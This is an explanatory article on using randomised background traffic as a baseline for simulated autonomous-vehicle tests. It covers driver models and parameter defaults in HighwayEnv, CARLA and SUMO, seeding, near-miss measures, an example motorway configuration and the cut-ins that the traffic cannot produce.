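# Domain randomisation as a baseline for driving test scenarios: what randomised traffic can and cannot reveal about autonomous vehicles

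## Simulated driving tests and the idea of domain randomisation

An autonomous vehicle uses sensors to observe the road and software to work out what is there and what to do next, then steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. Developers test such vehicles on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulators, where software simulates the road and everything on it. The simplest way to fill a simulated road with traffic is to choose the other vehicles' speeds, lane changes and starting positions at random, run the simulation many times and count what goes wrong. This general procedure is called domain randomisation. Because it is a crude way to look for faults, researchers often use it as a baseline for judging more sophisticated methods.

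The ego vehicle is the simulated vehicle whose driving system is under test. Every other vehicle is a background vehicle, controlled by the tester's software. A run, which many papers call an episode, is one simulation from its starting state to a collision, a time limit or the end of the route. Each run simulates a scenario, which *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines as the combination of the static environment (road shape, signs, traffic lights), the starting condition of everything that moves, and the sequence of behaviours that follows. Randomised traffic usually keeps the static environment fixed and varies the other two.

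### How a closed-loop test works

The simulator advances in steps of a fraction of a second. At each step, the ego vehicle's driving policy, which is a rule or a trained network, turns the vehicle's observations into steering, braking and acceleration. The background vehicles' actions usually come from a driver model, a formula for how a driver follows the vehicle ahead and changes lanes. The simulator then moves every vehicle, and a checker tests for collisions and broken traffic rules.

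Such a test is "closed-loop" because each vehicle's action changes what the others face at the next step. If the ego vehicle brakes, the car behind it can brake too. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, distinguishes closed-loop testing, in which simulated objects respond to the system, from open-loop testing, in which they do not, as when the system is tested against a recording of real traffic. This difference affects collision counts. Suppose a recorded car followed fifteen metres behind, and the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the original driver did. The recorded car drives into it because it cannot respond, so the collision is an artefact of the recording.

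In Farama Foundation's *Highway*, a task in a small simulator called HighwayEnv, the ego vehicle by default shares a straight four-lane road with 50 other vehicles for 40 seconds. The simulator computes 15 steps a second, but the driving policy decides only once a second, so a full run has 600 steps and 40 decisions. The ego vehicle starts at 25 metres per second. At that speed, if another car swerves just after a decision, the ego vehicle covers nearly 25 metres before its policy can respond. According to the source code that Farama Foundation publishes, the program places the background vehicles at random and randomises their behaviour at the start of each run, and the run ends when the ego vehicle crashes or the 40 seconds are up.

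There is also a variant that runs about fifteen times faster, with 20 background vehicles instead of 50 and five steps a second instead of fifteen. It checks only for collisions that involve the ego vehicle, so two background vehicles can overlap and carry on driving. This may not matter much for training a policy quickly, but in a test the ego vehicle can meet traffic that could not exist in reality.

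Simulators differ considerably in what their checkers record. HighwayEnv mostly checks for crashes. CARLA is a more detailed simulator with a public leaderboard for driving systems. Its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* covers collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, running red lights and stop signs, failing to yield to emergency vehicles, driving off the road, and driving too slowly for the surrounding traffic. The leaderboard also stops a run if the ego vehicle takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, because a vehicle could otherwise score well on collisions by never moving.

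CARLA then combines the violations into a penalty, P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of violations of type j and cⱼ is their weight (1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting another vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light). The score for a route is the percentage completed multiplied by P. A vehicle that finishes its route scores 100/1.7, or about 59, if its only violation is hitting another car, and 100/1.8, or about 56, if its only violations are running two red lights. The crash therefore lowers the score less than the two red lights do, which may be reasonable for ranking entries in a competition, but the score can't be used to work out how often a system crashes. To calculate a failure rate, the share of runs that end in a failure, the tester has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure and go back to the raw log, where CARLA lists each violation with its type and often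 its coordinates.

### Why developers simulate at all

Serious failures are rare on real roads, and the situations that might cause them are too many to list. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite" and consider it infeasible to establish safety by mileage alone. Researchers turned to scenario-based testing from about 2017. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, trace this change to a 2016 calculation by Kalra and Paddock, which showed that proving safety statistically from road miles would take an impractical amount of driving. Simulators suit scenario-based testing because simulated crashes hurt nobody and engineers can replay the same near miss after every change to the software.

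Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in February 2026 that its system had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and "billions of miles" in simulation (Waymo, 2026). That is at least ten simulated miles for each real one. The figures appeared in its announcement of the Waymo World Model, a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light). Engineers can use the model to place other road users where they want them, change the weather with a written prompt, or replay a real drive with a different decision by the vehicle. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way across the road.

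In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must combine simulation with track testing and real-world trials to demonstrate safety, and their virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

### Domain randomisation

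Waymo's engineers can request something specific in a simulated scene, such as an elephant. In domain randomisation, the tester sets only which features of the scene may vary and by how much, and the simulator draws their values at random.

Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization*, set out the standard form. The experimenter lists N parameters of the simulation and gives each a bounded range, from aᵢ to bᵢ. All the combinations that these ranges allow make up the randomisation space. For every run the program draws a point from this space uniformly, so that no combination is more likely than another. When each parameter has its own fixed range, this amounts to N independent draws:

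ξᵢ ~ Uniform(aᵢ, bᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

The simulator turns the drawn values into one concrete scenario, and the next run starts from a fresh draw. Anything not on the list keeps the same value in every run.

Under this definition, a failure rate from randomised traffic can be interpreted only alongside its sampling distribution (the ranges and probabilities from which the tester draws). In an invented example, a single background vehicle has a speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, a starting gap to the ego vehicle between 10 and 60 metres, and a lane change at some moment in the first 10 seconds. The ego vehicle fails only if the speed is below 21 metres per second, the gap is under 15 metres and the lane change comes during the fourth second. Each condition covers a tenth of its range. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the ego vehicle fails in one run out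 of 1,000 on average. If the tester widens the range of gaps to between 10 and 110 metres, the same ego vehicle fails in one run out of 2,000.

Domain randomisation came from robotics. Robots learn faster and more safely in simulation, but what they learn often fails on real hardware because the simulator gets friction, delays or appearance slightly wrong, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) varied the simulator so much that the real world would look to the network like one more variation, rather than trying to make the simulator more accurate.

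Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They used simulated images and, for each one, randomised the positions and textures of the objects, the number of irrelevant objects (up to ten), the lights, the camera and the image noise. The textures were unrealistic flat colours, gradients and checker patterns, and the camera moved within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 centimetres. When tested on 480 webcam photographs of eight real objects, the detectors had an average error of about 1.5 centimetres, which was accurate enough for a robot to pick things out of clutter. The error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres, so the gap between simulated and real performance had narrowed enough to be useful but had not closed.

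They credit several earlier attempts. In one, a team taught a robot to pivot a tool in its gripper using a simulator with random friction and delays, and the skill carried over to the real robot. This is closer to randomising traffic than randomising textures is, because it changed how the simulated world behaved and not only how it looked.

### From training to testing

A tester can take over this procedure without altering a line of it, but the purpose is then a different one. In robotics the network learns from each draw, and variety is supposed to make it robust, so that it still works in conditions it has never met. In a driving test nothing learns. The driving policy stays as it is, and variety is supposed to expose failures, because an ego vehicle that meets more kinds of situation is more likely to meet one it handles badly. (Some developers also train driving policies on randomised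 traffic, which complicates the test of such a policy.)

Driving tests also need realism for a reason that did not apply to Tobin and colleagues, who could train their detector on absurd images of tables as long as it worked on the webcam afterwards. If the random draw puts a car in the ego vehicle's lane, two metres ahead and at half its speed, the checker records a collision that no driving system could have prevented. The tester also has no built-in equivalent of the webcam for checking whether the randomisation has worked, so somebody has to look at the failures and judge them.

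### Other ways to generate scenarios

Random drawing is one of roughly four families of scenario generation, though surveys sort them differently. Data-driven methods replay recorded traffic or train a model to imitate it, so they inherit its main weakness, a scarcity of dangerous events. Knowledge-based methods start from experts, traffic law or formal descriptions of the road; *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the hand-designed scenarios of the CARLA leaderboard as an example. Adversarial methods use the ego vehicle's responses to make the traffic harder for it, in some cases by training the background vehicles to cause failures. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has a related category, search-based methods, in which an algorithm searches the possible scenarios for critical ones. Surveys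 often give random generation no category of its own. Ding and colleagues place random perturbation under data-driven methods because the companies they describe used it to create variations of recorded scenes. Waymo, for instance, reconstructed fatal crashes and randomly varied their important parameters.

Ding and colleagues also give a formula that distinguishes random from adversarial generation. Let θ be the settings of the distribution that produces scenarios, and let g measure how badly the ego vehicle does, such as its collision rate. The search for safety-critical scenarios is a search for the θ that maximises the expected value of g. With randomised traffic, the tester chooses θ before the first run and keeps it fixed, so the average of g over the runs estimates how badly the ego vehicle does in that traffic. An adversarial method raises g by changing the traffic, so the collision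 rate it produces no longer describes the traffic it started with.

### What the baseline is for

If a new adversarial method produces collisions in 300 out of 1,000 runs, the method may be powerful, or the ego vehicle may just drive badly. Researchers can tell which by comparing the result with a baseline, a simple, well-understood procedure applied to the same ego vehicle, on the same road, for the same number of runs. If randomised traffic is the baseline and causes 280 collisions, the new method has added very little, but if it causes only three, the new method has found collisions that rarely happen by chance.

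Random generation is the natural choice for this job. The tester has no network to train and no traffic data to collect, and only has to run the simulation. The method also needs no knowledge of the ego vehicle, so the tester can put the same traffic in front of two competing systems, or two versions of the same system, without having tuned it to the weaknesses of either. The tests are also easy to reproduce, since anyone with the simulator, the ego vehicle, the ranges and the random seed (the number that starts the random generator) should be able to recreate every run. The 2022 text of the European Commission regulation, since amended, requires manufacturers who use random models in virtual tests to be able to re-run them deterministically.

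Robotics researchers also use uniform randomisation as a baseline. Raparthy and colleagues compared it with a method that learns which simulated environments to show a robot arm. On two tasks, reaching a target and pushing a puck, the learned selection gave more accurate and more consistent results, both in simulation and on real arms. The random draws were therefore not all equally useful. But they also note that experimenters often pick the randomisation ranges by trial and error. This is a general weakness of random baselines, because the ranges determine how strong the baseline is, and the person who sets them usually hopes to beat it.

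*Learning from Risk* (2025) proposes a generator of dangerous scenarios guided by a language model. Its random baseline adds noise to parameters of existing scenarios, such as a vehicle's acceleration or the duration of a lane change, and the paper describes the resulting variability as limited. This baseline is easier to beat than one that generates new traffic from wide ranges of parameters.

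## Setting up randomised traffic

A tester makes nearly all the decisions about randomised traffic before the first run. They choose a road, a traffic density and a driver model for the background vehicles, and decide which parameters to vary and over what ranges. The program then draws a set of values for each run. The tester fixes and logs the random seed, starts the simulation, and records the failures and near misses. Common simulators have defaults for most of this, and some of the defaults leave very little randomness in the traffic.

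### The road and the traffic density

A straight motorway is a convenient first road because it has no junctions or traffic lights, which would need their own rules. Choosing the traffic density takes more thought. An ego vehicle alone on the road has no other vehicles to collide with, and in a slow, dense queue vehicles have no room to change lanes, so most cut-ins happen at intermediate densities.

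In some simulators the tester sets the density directly, by placing vehicles on the road at the start. CARLA's *Traffic manager*, a tutorial for the software that drives CARLA's background vehicles, uses a script that randomly picks up to 50 predefined starting points on the map and tries to place a vehicle at each. If an attempt fails, the script continues with one fewer vehicle, so the log should include the number of vehicles that actually appeared.

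SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, can add vehicles at the start of the road instead. According to SUMO's *Randomness*, the tester can give each second a fixed probability of an arrival, or draw the time between arrivals from an exponential distribution. Traffic density is the flow divided by the speed. If 1,200 vehicles an hour enter a lane and drive at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the lane holds about 11 vehicles per kilometre, one every 90 metres. The average time between arrivals is three seconds, but with an exponential distribution about 28% of the gaps are shorter than one second. SUMO holds back a vehicle that does not fit safely, so the shortest of these gaps do not occur on the road.

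Two of SUMO's defaults are wrong for a motorway. A vehicle enters at a standstill and in the rightmost lane unless the tester specifies otherwise (SUMO, *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*).

### Two formulas for a driver

HighwayEnv's background vehicles follow two standard driver models. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls speed, and MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane change") controls lane changes. Farama Foundation's *Behavior* gives the formulas for both.

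IDM calculates a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (D/d)²]

D = d₀ + T·v + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its desired speed, d the distance to the vehicle ahead and Δv the closing speed (the vehicle's speed minus that of the vehicle ahead). D, the distance the driver would like to keep, is the sum of a minimum distance d₀, a time gap T multiplied by the speed, and an extra margin for closing in on a slower vehicle. The constants a and b are the highest acceleration and deceleration the driver finds comfortable, and δ controls how acceleration fades as the vehicle approaches its desired speed.

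On an empty road, only the speed term matters, and acceleration falls to zero when v reaches v₀. When the vehicle is following another, the distance term grows as d shrinks, and the vehicle brakes once the two terms add up to more than one.

MOBIL compares accelerations before and after a possible lane change, using IDM to predict them. Let A be the current acceleration of the vehicle that might change lanes, Aₙ that of the vehicle that would end up behind it in the new lane, and Aₒ that of the vehicle behind it now. A prime marks the predicted value after the change. The vehicle changes lanes only if both of these conditions hold:

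A′ₙ ≥ −b_safe

(A′ − A) + p · [(A′ₙ − Aₙ) + (A′ₒ − Aₒ)] ≥ Δa_th

The first, a safety condition, requires that the new follower not have to brake harder than b_safe. The second requires a gain of at least Δa_th, and the politeness p sets how much the two followers' gains and losses count towards it. The default values come from the documentation and from the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*.

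| Symbol | Meaning | HighwayEnv default |
|---|---|---|
| T | desired time gap | 1.5 s |
| d₀ | minimum distance in a standing queue | 10 m, including a 5 m vehicle |
| a | comfortable acceleration | 3 m/s² |
| b | comfortable deceleration | 5 m/s² |
| δ | exponent of the speed term | 4 |
| p | politeness | 0 |
| Δa_th | required gain | 0.2 m/s² |
| b_safe | maximum imposed braking | 2 m/s² |

Suppose a background vehicle with a desired speed of 30 m/s is driving at 25 m/s, 50 metres behind a vehicle doing 20 m/s. With the defaults, D is about 64 metres. The speed term is 0.48 and the distance term is 1.62, so the vehicle brakes at 3.3 m/s². If the next lane is empty ahead, the vehicle could accelerate there at about 1.6 m/s². Changing lanes would therefore improve its acceleration by nearly 5 m/s², far more than the required 0.2 m/s².

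Whether the car may change lanes depends on the new follower. If the follower is 60 metres back and travelling at 28 m/s, also with a desired speed of 30 m/s, MOBIL predicts it would have to brake at 2.6 m/s² and forbids the change. MOBIL allows the change if the follower is at least about 66 metres back. Since politeness is zero by default, inconvenience to the follower doesn't count as long as its predicted braking stays within the limit. The braking limit also means that this traffic contains few abrupt cut-ins.

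HighwayEnv checks for a lane change about once a second, and only for vehicles moving at 1 m/s or more. It also caps IDM's acceleration and braking at 6 m/s².

### How little HighwayEnv randomises

HighwayEnv's built-in function `randomize_behavior` varies drivers less than its name suggests. For IDM vehicles, it changes only δ, which it draws uniformly between 3.5 and 4.5. The time gap, comfortable braking and all three lane-change parameters are the same for every vehicle.

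δ has little effect. In the example above, the vehicle brakes at 3.4 m/s² with δ = 3.5 and at 3.2 m/s² with δ = 4.5. At any speed up to the desired speed, moving δ from one end of its range to the other changes the acceleration by less than 0.3 m/s². The time gap T has a much larger effect. In the same situation, the vehicle brakes at 1.6 m/s² if T is one second and at 5.4 m/s² if T is two seconds. A paper that reports "randomised driver behaviour" in HighwayEnv may therefore be describing traffic in which the drivers are practically identical and only their starting positions and speeds differ.

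An alternative vehicle type, LinearVehicle, computes acceleration as a weighted sum of three quantities: the difference from the desired speed, the difference from the speed of a slower vehicle ahead, and any shortfall in the safe distance. For this type, the function draws each weight between 0.5 and 1.5 times its default, which gives noticeably more variety. HighwayEnv also includes aggressive and defensive versions of LinearVehicle, but the function overwrites their acceleration weights with draws from the same ranges, so randomising aggressive vehicles removes most of what made them aggressive.

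A tester can easily write a replacement that draws T, a, b and the MOBIL parameters for each vehicle, but three details of the code affect the result.

First, when MOBIL predicts how hard the follower will brake, the program uses the lane-changer's parameters and takes only the speed and desired speed from the follower. A vehicle with a short time gap therefore also cuts in more closely. In the example above, lowering the lane-changer's time gap T from 1.5 to 0.8 seconds reduces the minimum distance for a lane change from about 66 metres to 45.

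The program also caps every vehicle's desired speed at its lane's speed limit. If the tester draws desired speeds evenly from above and below that limit, half the vehicles end up with the limit as their desired speed.

Finally, the program uses a desired speed of zero for any vehicle that does not have one. If the ego vehicle has no desired speed, IDM predicts extremely hard braking for it at any normal speed, and MOBIL then forbids every lane change that would make it the new follower. A few trial runs are worthwhile to confirm that background vehicles do cut in front of the ego vehicle.

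### Controls in CARLA

CARLA's Traffic Manager, the module that drives its background vehicles, exposes its own controls instead of the constants of IDM or MOBIL. The tester can set most of them separately for each vehicle. They include a percentage difference from the speed limit, a distance to the vehicle ahead, percentages for random lane changes to the left and right, and percentage chances of ignoring traffic lights, signs, pedestrians or other vehicles. Another control makes a background vehicle ignore one specific vehicle, which could be the ego vehicle.

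The speed setting is easy to get backwards. In CARLA's *Parameters.cpp*, a setting of x gives a target speed of the limit multiplied by (1 − x/100), so 20 means 80% of the limit and −20 means 120%. An older manual, CARLA's *Traffic Manager*, describes a setting of 80 as driving at 80% of the limit. By the formula, it gives 20%, so on a 120 km/h motorway the vehicle would target 24 km/h instead of 96 km/h. The manual also gives the default speed as 70% of the limit, whereas in the source code the setting starts at zero, which means 100%. Testers should therefore set the speed explicitly.

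CARLA makes a fresh lane-change draw for every vehicle at every step (*LocalizationStage.cpp*), and the lane-change percentage is the chance that each draw succeeds, not the share of vehicles that change lanes. The tutorial uses steps of 0.05 seconds, so each vehicle gets 20 draws a second. With a setting of 10, the chance of at least one successful draw within a second is 88%. Even with a setting of 1, it is 18% within a second and 87% within ten. For a vehicle to average one successful draw a minute in a given direction, the setting has to be about 0.08. Halving the step length later would double that rate.

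After changing lanes, a vehicle has to travel for about ten seconds before it can change again. So with any setting above a few per cent, vehicles on a multi-lane road change lanes roughly as often as the program allows.

When a random draw triggers a lane change in CARLA, the simulator forces the change. It checks that there is a lane on that side and that the vehicle isn't in a junction, but not whether another vehicle is in the way. CARLA's ordinary lane changes happen only when there is another vehicle some way ahead in the same lane, whatever its speed, and the neighbouring lane is free. A tester can switch these off and keep the random ones. Random lane changes are therefore far more dangerous in CARLA than in HighwayEnv, where every change has to pass MOBIL's braking test.

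The following distance is set in metres and does not grow with speed as it does in IDM. A 30-metre setting gives a time gap of about one second at 30 metres per second and six seconds at 5 metres per second. The manual demonstrates these controls with one reckless car that ignores all traffic lights, leaves no safety distance and drives at 120% of the speed limit.

### Controls in SUMO

In SUMO, the main source of variety is the speed factor, which is multiplied by the speed limit to give a vehicle's desired speed. SUMO draws this factor once for each vehicle, when it creates the vehicle. For passenger cars, the default is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, so about 95% of cars have a desired speed between 80% and 120% of the limit. According to the manual, this spread matters because the gaps between vehicles stay the same for a long time if all vehicles have the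 same desired speed.

The `sigma` parameter sets driver imperfection, from 0 for perfect driving to 1, with a default of 0.5. It makes vehicles vary their speed at random. SUMO's default driver model, by Stefan Krauß, uses `sigma`, but SUMO's version of IDM isn't listed among the models that do, so randomising `sigma` has no effect on vehicles that use IDM.

SUMO divides the gap a vehicle requires in the new lane by its assertiveness setting, `lcAssertive`, so a vehicle set to 2 accepts half the usual gap. This setting matters particularly with IDM, whose default parameters lead to very conservative gap acceptance, according to SUMO's manual. The `lcSpeedGain` setting controls how readily vehicles change lanes to drive faster.

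Commercial tools may add another layer of behaviour to these models. In Foretellix's *Foretify's SUMO Behavioral Model Engine*, background vehicles avoid collisions by default. They intervene when the time to collision falls below two seconds, and they do not move into an occupied lane. The tester can turn this off for an individual manoeuvre. If it is left on, background vehicles will avoid some collisions that the ego vehicle should have avoided itself. For example, a car approaching too fast from behind will brake even if the ego vehicle has carelessly pulled out in front of it.

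### Four meanings of "random"

Papers use "random traffic" for at least four different set-ups. The differences are large enough that two random baselines may have little in common.

In domain randomisation, randomised traffic most often means traffic with random driver parameters. Each background vehicle receives its own desired speed, time gap or politeness at the start and then follows its driver model consistently. The driver may be impatient or timid, but brakes and changes lanes only for reasons defined in the model.

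In other set-ups, vehicles take random actions, with a new draw at every step. CARLA's random lane changes and SUMO's driver imperfection work like this. In SUMO's default traffic, a random speed factor determines each vehicle's maximum speed, while a separate random fluctuation changes its actual speed from step to step (Jakob, 2021, in a reply on SUMO's mailing list).

Random actions can produce behaviour that no rule-following driver would show, but small independent ones tend to cancel out. If a vehicle draws a random acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s² every 0.05 seconds, its speed after five seconds has typically changed by only about 0.6 m/s. If it draws once and keeps that value for the five seconds, the typical change is ten times as large. SUMO has a setting for how often its random driver imperfection changes, so that the length of a simulation step does not determine this by accident.

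Random starting states vary the vehicles' initial positions and speeds from run to run, though the vehicles themselves may all be identical. HighwayEnv's default traffic is close to this. SUMO accepts the value "random" for a vehicle's starting lane, position and speed. Random starts easily create many arrangements of traffic, but the driver model then controls the vehicles, and after some seconds it may have removed whatever was unusual about the start.

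Finally, a tester can pick at random from a library of recorded scenarios. Each scenario really happened, at least until the ego vehicle departs from what the original driver did. The tester sets no parameter ranges, but the failure rate depends on how the library was compiled. A library of near-crashes will give a much higher rate than one of ordinary commutes. Some researchers combine the approaches by adding random noise to recorded scenarios. The random baseline in *Learning from Risk* similarly adds random noise to existing scenarios.

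A useful description of a random baseline includes what the program randomises and how often it draws each value. "Random lane changes" alone could mean that the program randomises the politeness parameter in MOBIL, a lane-change model, or that vehicles change lanes without checking for a safe gap.

### Choosing ranges and drawing values

The tester should first find out which parameters matter. A simple way is to take one run, move a single parameter from one end of its range to the other, and see whether the traffic changes. Changing HighwayEnv's δ, for example, would have little effect. Parameters like this are best left fixed, since varying them makes the configuration longer without adding much variety.

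For the remaining parameters, the limits of each range need a reason that others can dispute, such as a speed limit, the brakes of an ordinary car or a simulator's documented default. Wide ranges include more kinds of driver, but many runs then test combinations that are harmless or absurd. Drawing each value independently also produces combinations that are rare on real roads, such as a very slow driver who follows very closely. These may be useful in a test, but the resulting failure rate does not predict how often the vehicle would fail in real traffic.

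The program should make most of these draws separately for each vehicle. If it draws one desired speed per run and gives it to every vehicle, traffic will be faster in some runs than in others, but vehicles will rarely overtake each other.

Independent draws can put two vehicles in the same place, so starting positions need a check. The usual remedy is to reject the position and draw again. This changes the sampling distribution slightly, making close starts rarer than the stated ranges imply. The log should therefore include the rejection rule and the number of rejections.

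### Seeds and reproducibility

SUMO is deterministic by default. Its random generator starts from the seed 23423 unless the tester sets another, so 1,000 runs of the same simulation with the default seed are identical. The option `--random` picks a new seed each time, but the tester then cannot easily reproduce a run because they don't know its seed, according to a reply in *Sumo Random* (2025) on the SUMO mailing list. It is better to number the runs and use each run's number as its seed.

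CARLA 0.9.11 added a deterministic mode to the Traffic Manager (*What better way to round off the year than with the release*, 2020). The mode needs a seed, and both the simulated world and the Traffic Manager must be in synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the tester's program before each step. According to a community-hosted copy of CARLA's *Traffic Manager* manual, the tester must also set the seed again every time they reload the world. CARLA's tutorial sets a separate seed for Python because the script, not the Traffic Manager, chooses the vehicles and their starting points.

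A seed reproduces a run only if everything else is the same. SUMO's developers expect identical results from the same version with the same inputs, but list some exceptions between operating systems. The log should therefore include the simulator version, the ego vehicle's software version and the drawn values themselves, because those values can still be used after an update stops the seed from reproducing the run.

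Random draws during a run also complicate comparisons between two versions of a driving system. In CARLA, all vehicles take their lane-change draws in turn from a single sequence of random numbers, and a vehicle below a minimum speed skips its draws. If the new version of the ego vehicle brakes earlier and slows the car behind it below that speed, that car skips a draw, and every vehicle that draws after it receives a different number than it did with the old version. The traffic may then diverge in places unrelated to the ego vehicle's decision. If the random parameters are drawn before the start, both versions at least face the same drivers.

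### Running the test and recording near misses

A few dozen runs with IDM driving the ego vehicle can reveal problems in the traffic setup before the main test. If no vehicle ever cuts in front of the ego vehicle, the traffic is too sparse or not aggressive enough to test much. If the ego vehicle crashes in the first two seconds of many runs, the starting positions are probably at fault.

For each collision, the log should record the time, the vehicles involved, their speeds, and which part of each vehicle made contact. It should include collisions between background vehicles, which aren't failures of the ego vehicle but may leave a wreck in its lane. Every vehicle's position and speed over roughly the last ten seconds are usually enough to work out what happened.

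Near misses are useful because they are more frequent than collisions and show where the ego vehicle came close to failing. A common measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, but the same value can describe situations of different severity. Suppose the car ahead keeps a constant speed. If the ego vehicle is 9 metres behind it and closing at 6 metres per second, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds, and steady braking at 2 m/s² is enough to avoid a crash. At 30 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the time to collision is also 1.5 seconds, but the ego vehicle needs to brake at 6.7 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Recording the required braking (the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap) alongside the time to collision separates the two cases.

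The tester has to set the thresholds for a near miss before looking at the results. It would be reasonable, for example, to count one whenever the time to collision falls below two seconds and the required braking exceeds 4 m/s².

### An example: a three-lane motorway

The following configuration uses IDM and MOBIL with random parameters and starting states. It leaves out random actions so that every manoeuvre in the log can be explained. The values are a starting point rather than a standard.

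The road is straight and dry, with three lanes and a limit of 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second). The ego vehicle starts in the middle lane at 30 metres per second, so that other vehicles can cut in from either side. Each run lasts 40 seconds, and the background vehicles start within 500 metres of the ego vehicle in either direction. A truck 8 metres per second slower than the ego vehicle falls back 320 metres in that time, so the ego vehicle still has traffic around it when the run ends. The simulator computes 20 steps a second.

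Except where the table gives another distribution, the program draws uniformly and independently, once for each vehicle. Gaps are from bumper to bumper.

| Parameter | Value or range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Density, one draw per run | 8 to 20 vehicles per km in each lane | From nearly free driving to spacing of 50 m, at which drivers begin to hold each other up |
| Starting position | Anywhere in the kilometre; redraw if the vehicle behind would need to brake harder than 3 m/s² | Removes crashes that the starting state makes almost inevitable |
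| Starting speed | The vehicle's own desired speed | Avoids a run that opens with all the traffic accelerating |
| Vehicle type | Car; in the right-hand lane, a truck with probability 0.4 | Slow trucks give faster drivers a reason to change lanes |
| Desired speed of cars | Normal, mean 33.3 m/s, standard deviation 10%, cut off at 75% and 125% | SUMO's default spread without its rare extremes |
| Desired speed of trucks | 22 to 25 m/s | Common truck limits of 80 to 90 km/h |
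| Time gap T | 0.8 to 2.2 s | Centred on HighwayEnv's 1.5 s; the low end is tailgating |
| Comfortable acceleration a | 1 to 3 m/s²; trucks 0.5 to 1 m/s² | Gentle drivers up to HighwayEnv's default |
| Comfortable deceleration b | 2 to 5 m/s² | Early, gentle braking up to HighwayEnv's default |
| Politeness p | 0 to 0.5 | From selfish drivers to ones who count others' losses at half weight |
| Required gain Δa_th | 0.1 to 1 m/s² | From restless drivers to ones who mostly stay in lane |
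| Maximum imposed braking b_safe | 2 to 5 m/s² | Allows harder cut-ins than the default of 2 but stays under HighwayEnv's braking cap of 6 |
| Minimum gap d₀ and exponent δ | Fixed at 2.5 m and 4 | Neither has much effect at motorway speeds |

To use this in HighwayEnv, the tester has to raise the lanes' speed limit to about 42 metres per second, or the program will cap the desired speeds of the faster cars. The tester also has to add the vehicle length to d₀, because HighwayEnv's distances include it.

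SUMO can use the same speeds, time gaps and accelerations, and its tool `createVehTypeDistribution.py` generates vehicle types with independently varied parameters. But SUMO has its own lane-changing models, so `lcAssertive` and `lcSpeedGain` have to replace the three MOBIL parameters. An `lcAssertive` value between 1 and 3 is a reasonable first guess, which the tester can adjust after counting the cut-ins in trial runs.

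In CARLA, the speeds become percentage differences from the speed limit, between −25 and 25 for cars and 25 and 34 for trucks. CARLA has no equivalent of the time gap or MOBIL. A tester could approximate the time gaps with following distances of about 27 to 73 metres, which would be right at 120 km/h but far too long in a queue.

The program draws eight numbers for each vehicle (its position, desired speed, time gap, two acceleration limits and three lane-change parameters). A run with 24 to 60 vehicles therefore uses roughly 190 to 480 numbers. A failure that needs several of these to take unusual values at once may not appear even in thousands of runs.

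## Behaviour that the randomised traffic cannot produce

A failure that needs an unusual combination of draws will turn up if the tester runs the simulation often enough. If its probability in each run is p > 0, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. But some failures begin with a manoeuvre that the background vehicles never make, whatever values the program draws. For these failures p is zero, so extra runs will not reveal them.

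The log shows no failures in either case, so the tester has to check the rules that control the background vehicles to find out which case applies.

### Why HighwayEnv has no close cut-ins

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at its desired speed of 30 m/s, and a car in the next lane is doing 25 m/s and considers moving in ahead of it. MOBIL forbids the move if IDM predicts that the ego vehicle would have to brake harder than 2 m/s². At the desired speed, IDM's speed term equals exactly 1 and cancels out, which leaves a predicted braking of a·(D/d)². With HighwayEnv's defaults:

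D = 10 + 1.5 × 30 + (30 × 5) / (2√(3 × 5)) ≈ 74 m

3 × (74/d)² ≤ 2, so d ≥ 74 × √1.5 ≈ 91 m

The program measures d from centre to centre. Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* gives every vehicle a length of 5 metres, so the other car stays in its lane unless the bumper-to-bumper gap to the ego vehicle is at least 86 metres, or nearly three seconds of driving at 30 m/s.

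More runs do not help, because the speed exponent δ is the only driver parameter that HighwayEnv randomises for IDM vehicles, and it has no effect here since (30/30)^δ is always 1.

The same calculation for other speeds, with the ego vehicle still at its desired 30 m/s, gives these limits:

| Speed of the car moving in | Desired gap D | Closest permitted cut-in (centre to centre) | Steady braking needed to avoid a crash |
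|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 55 m | 67 m | none |
| 25 m/s | 74 m | 91 m | 0.15 m/s² |
| 24 m/s | 78 m | 96 m | 0.20 m/s² |
| 21 m/s | 90 m | 110 m | 0.39 m/s² |

The last column shows the braking needed to avoid a crash, calculated from the gap between bumpers. These values are far below 2 m/s² because IDM predicts the much harder braking a driver would use to restore a comfortable gap. In every cut-in the rule permits at this speed, the ego vehicle could avoid a collision by easing off the accelerator.

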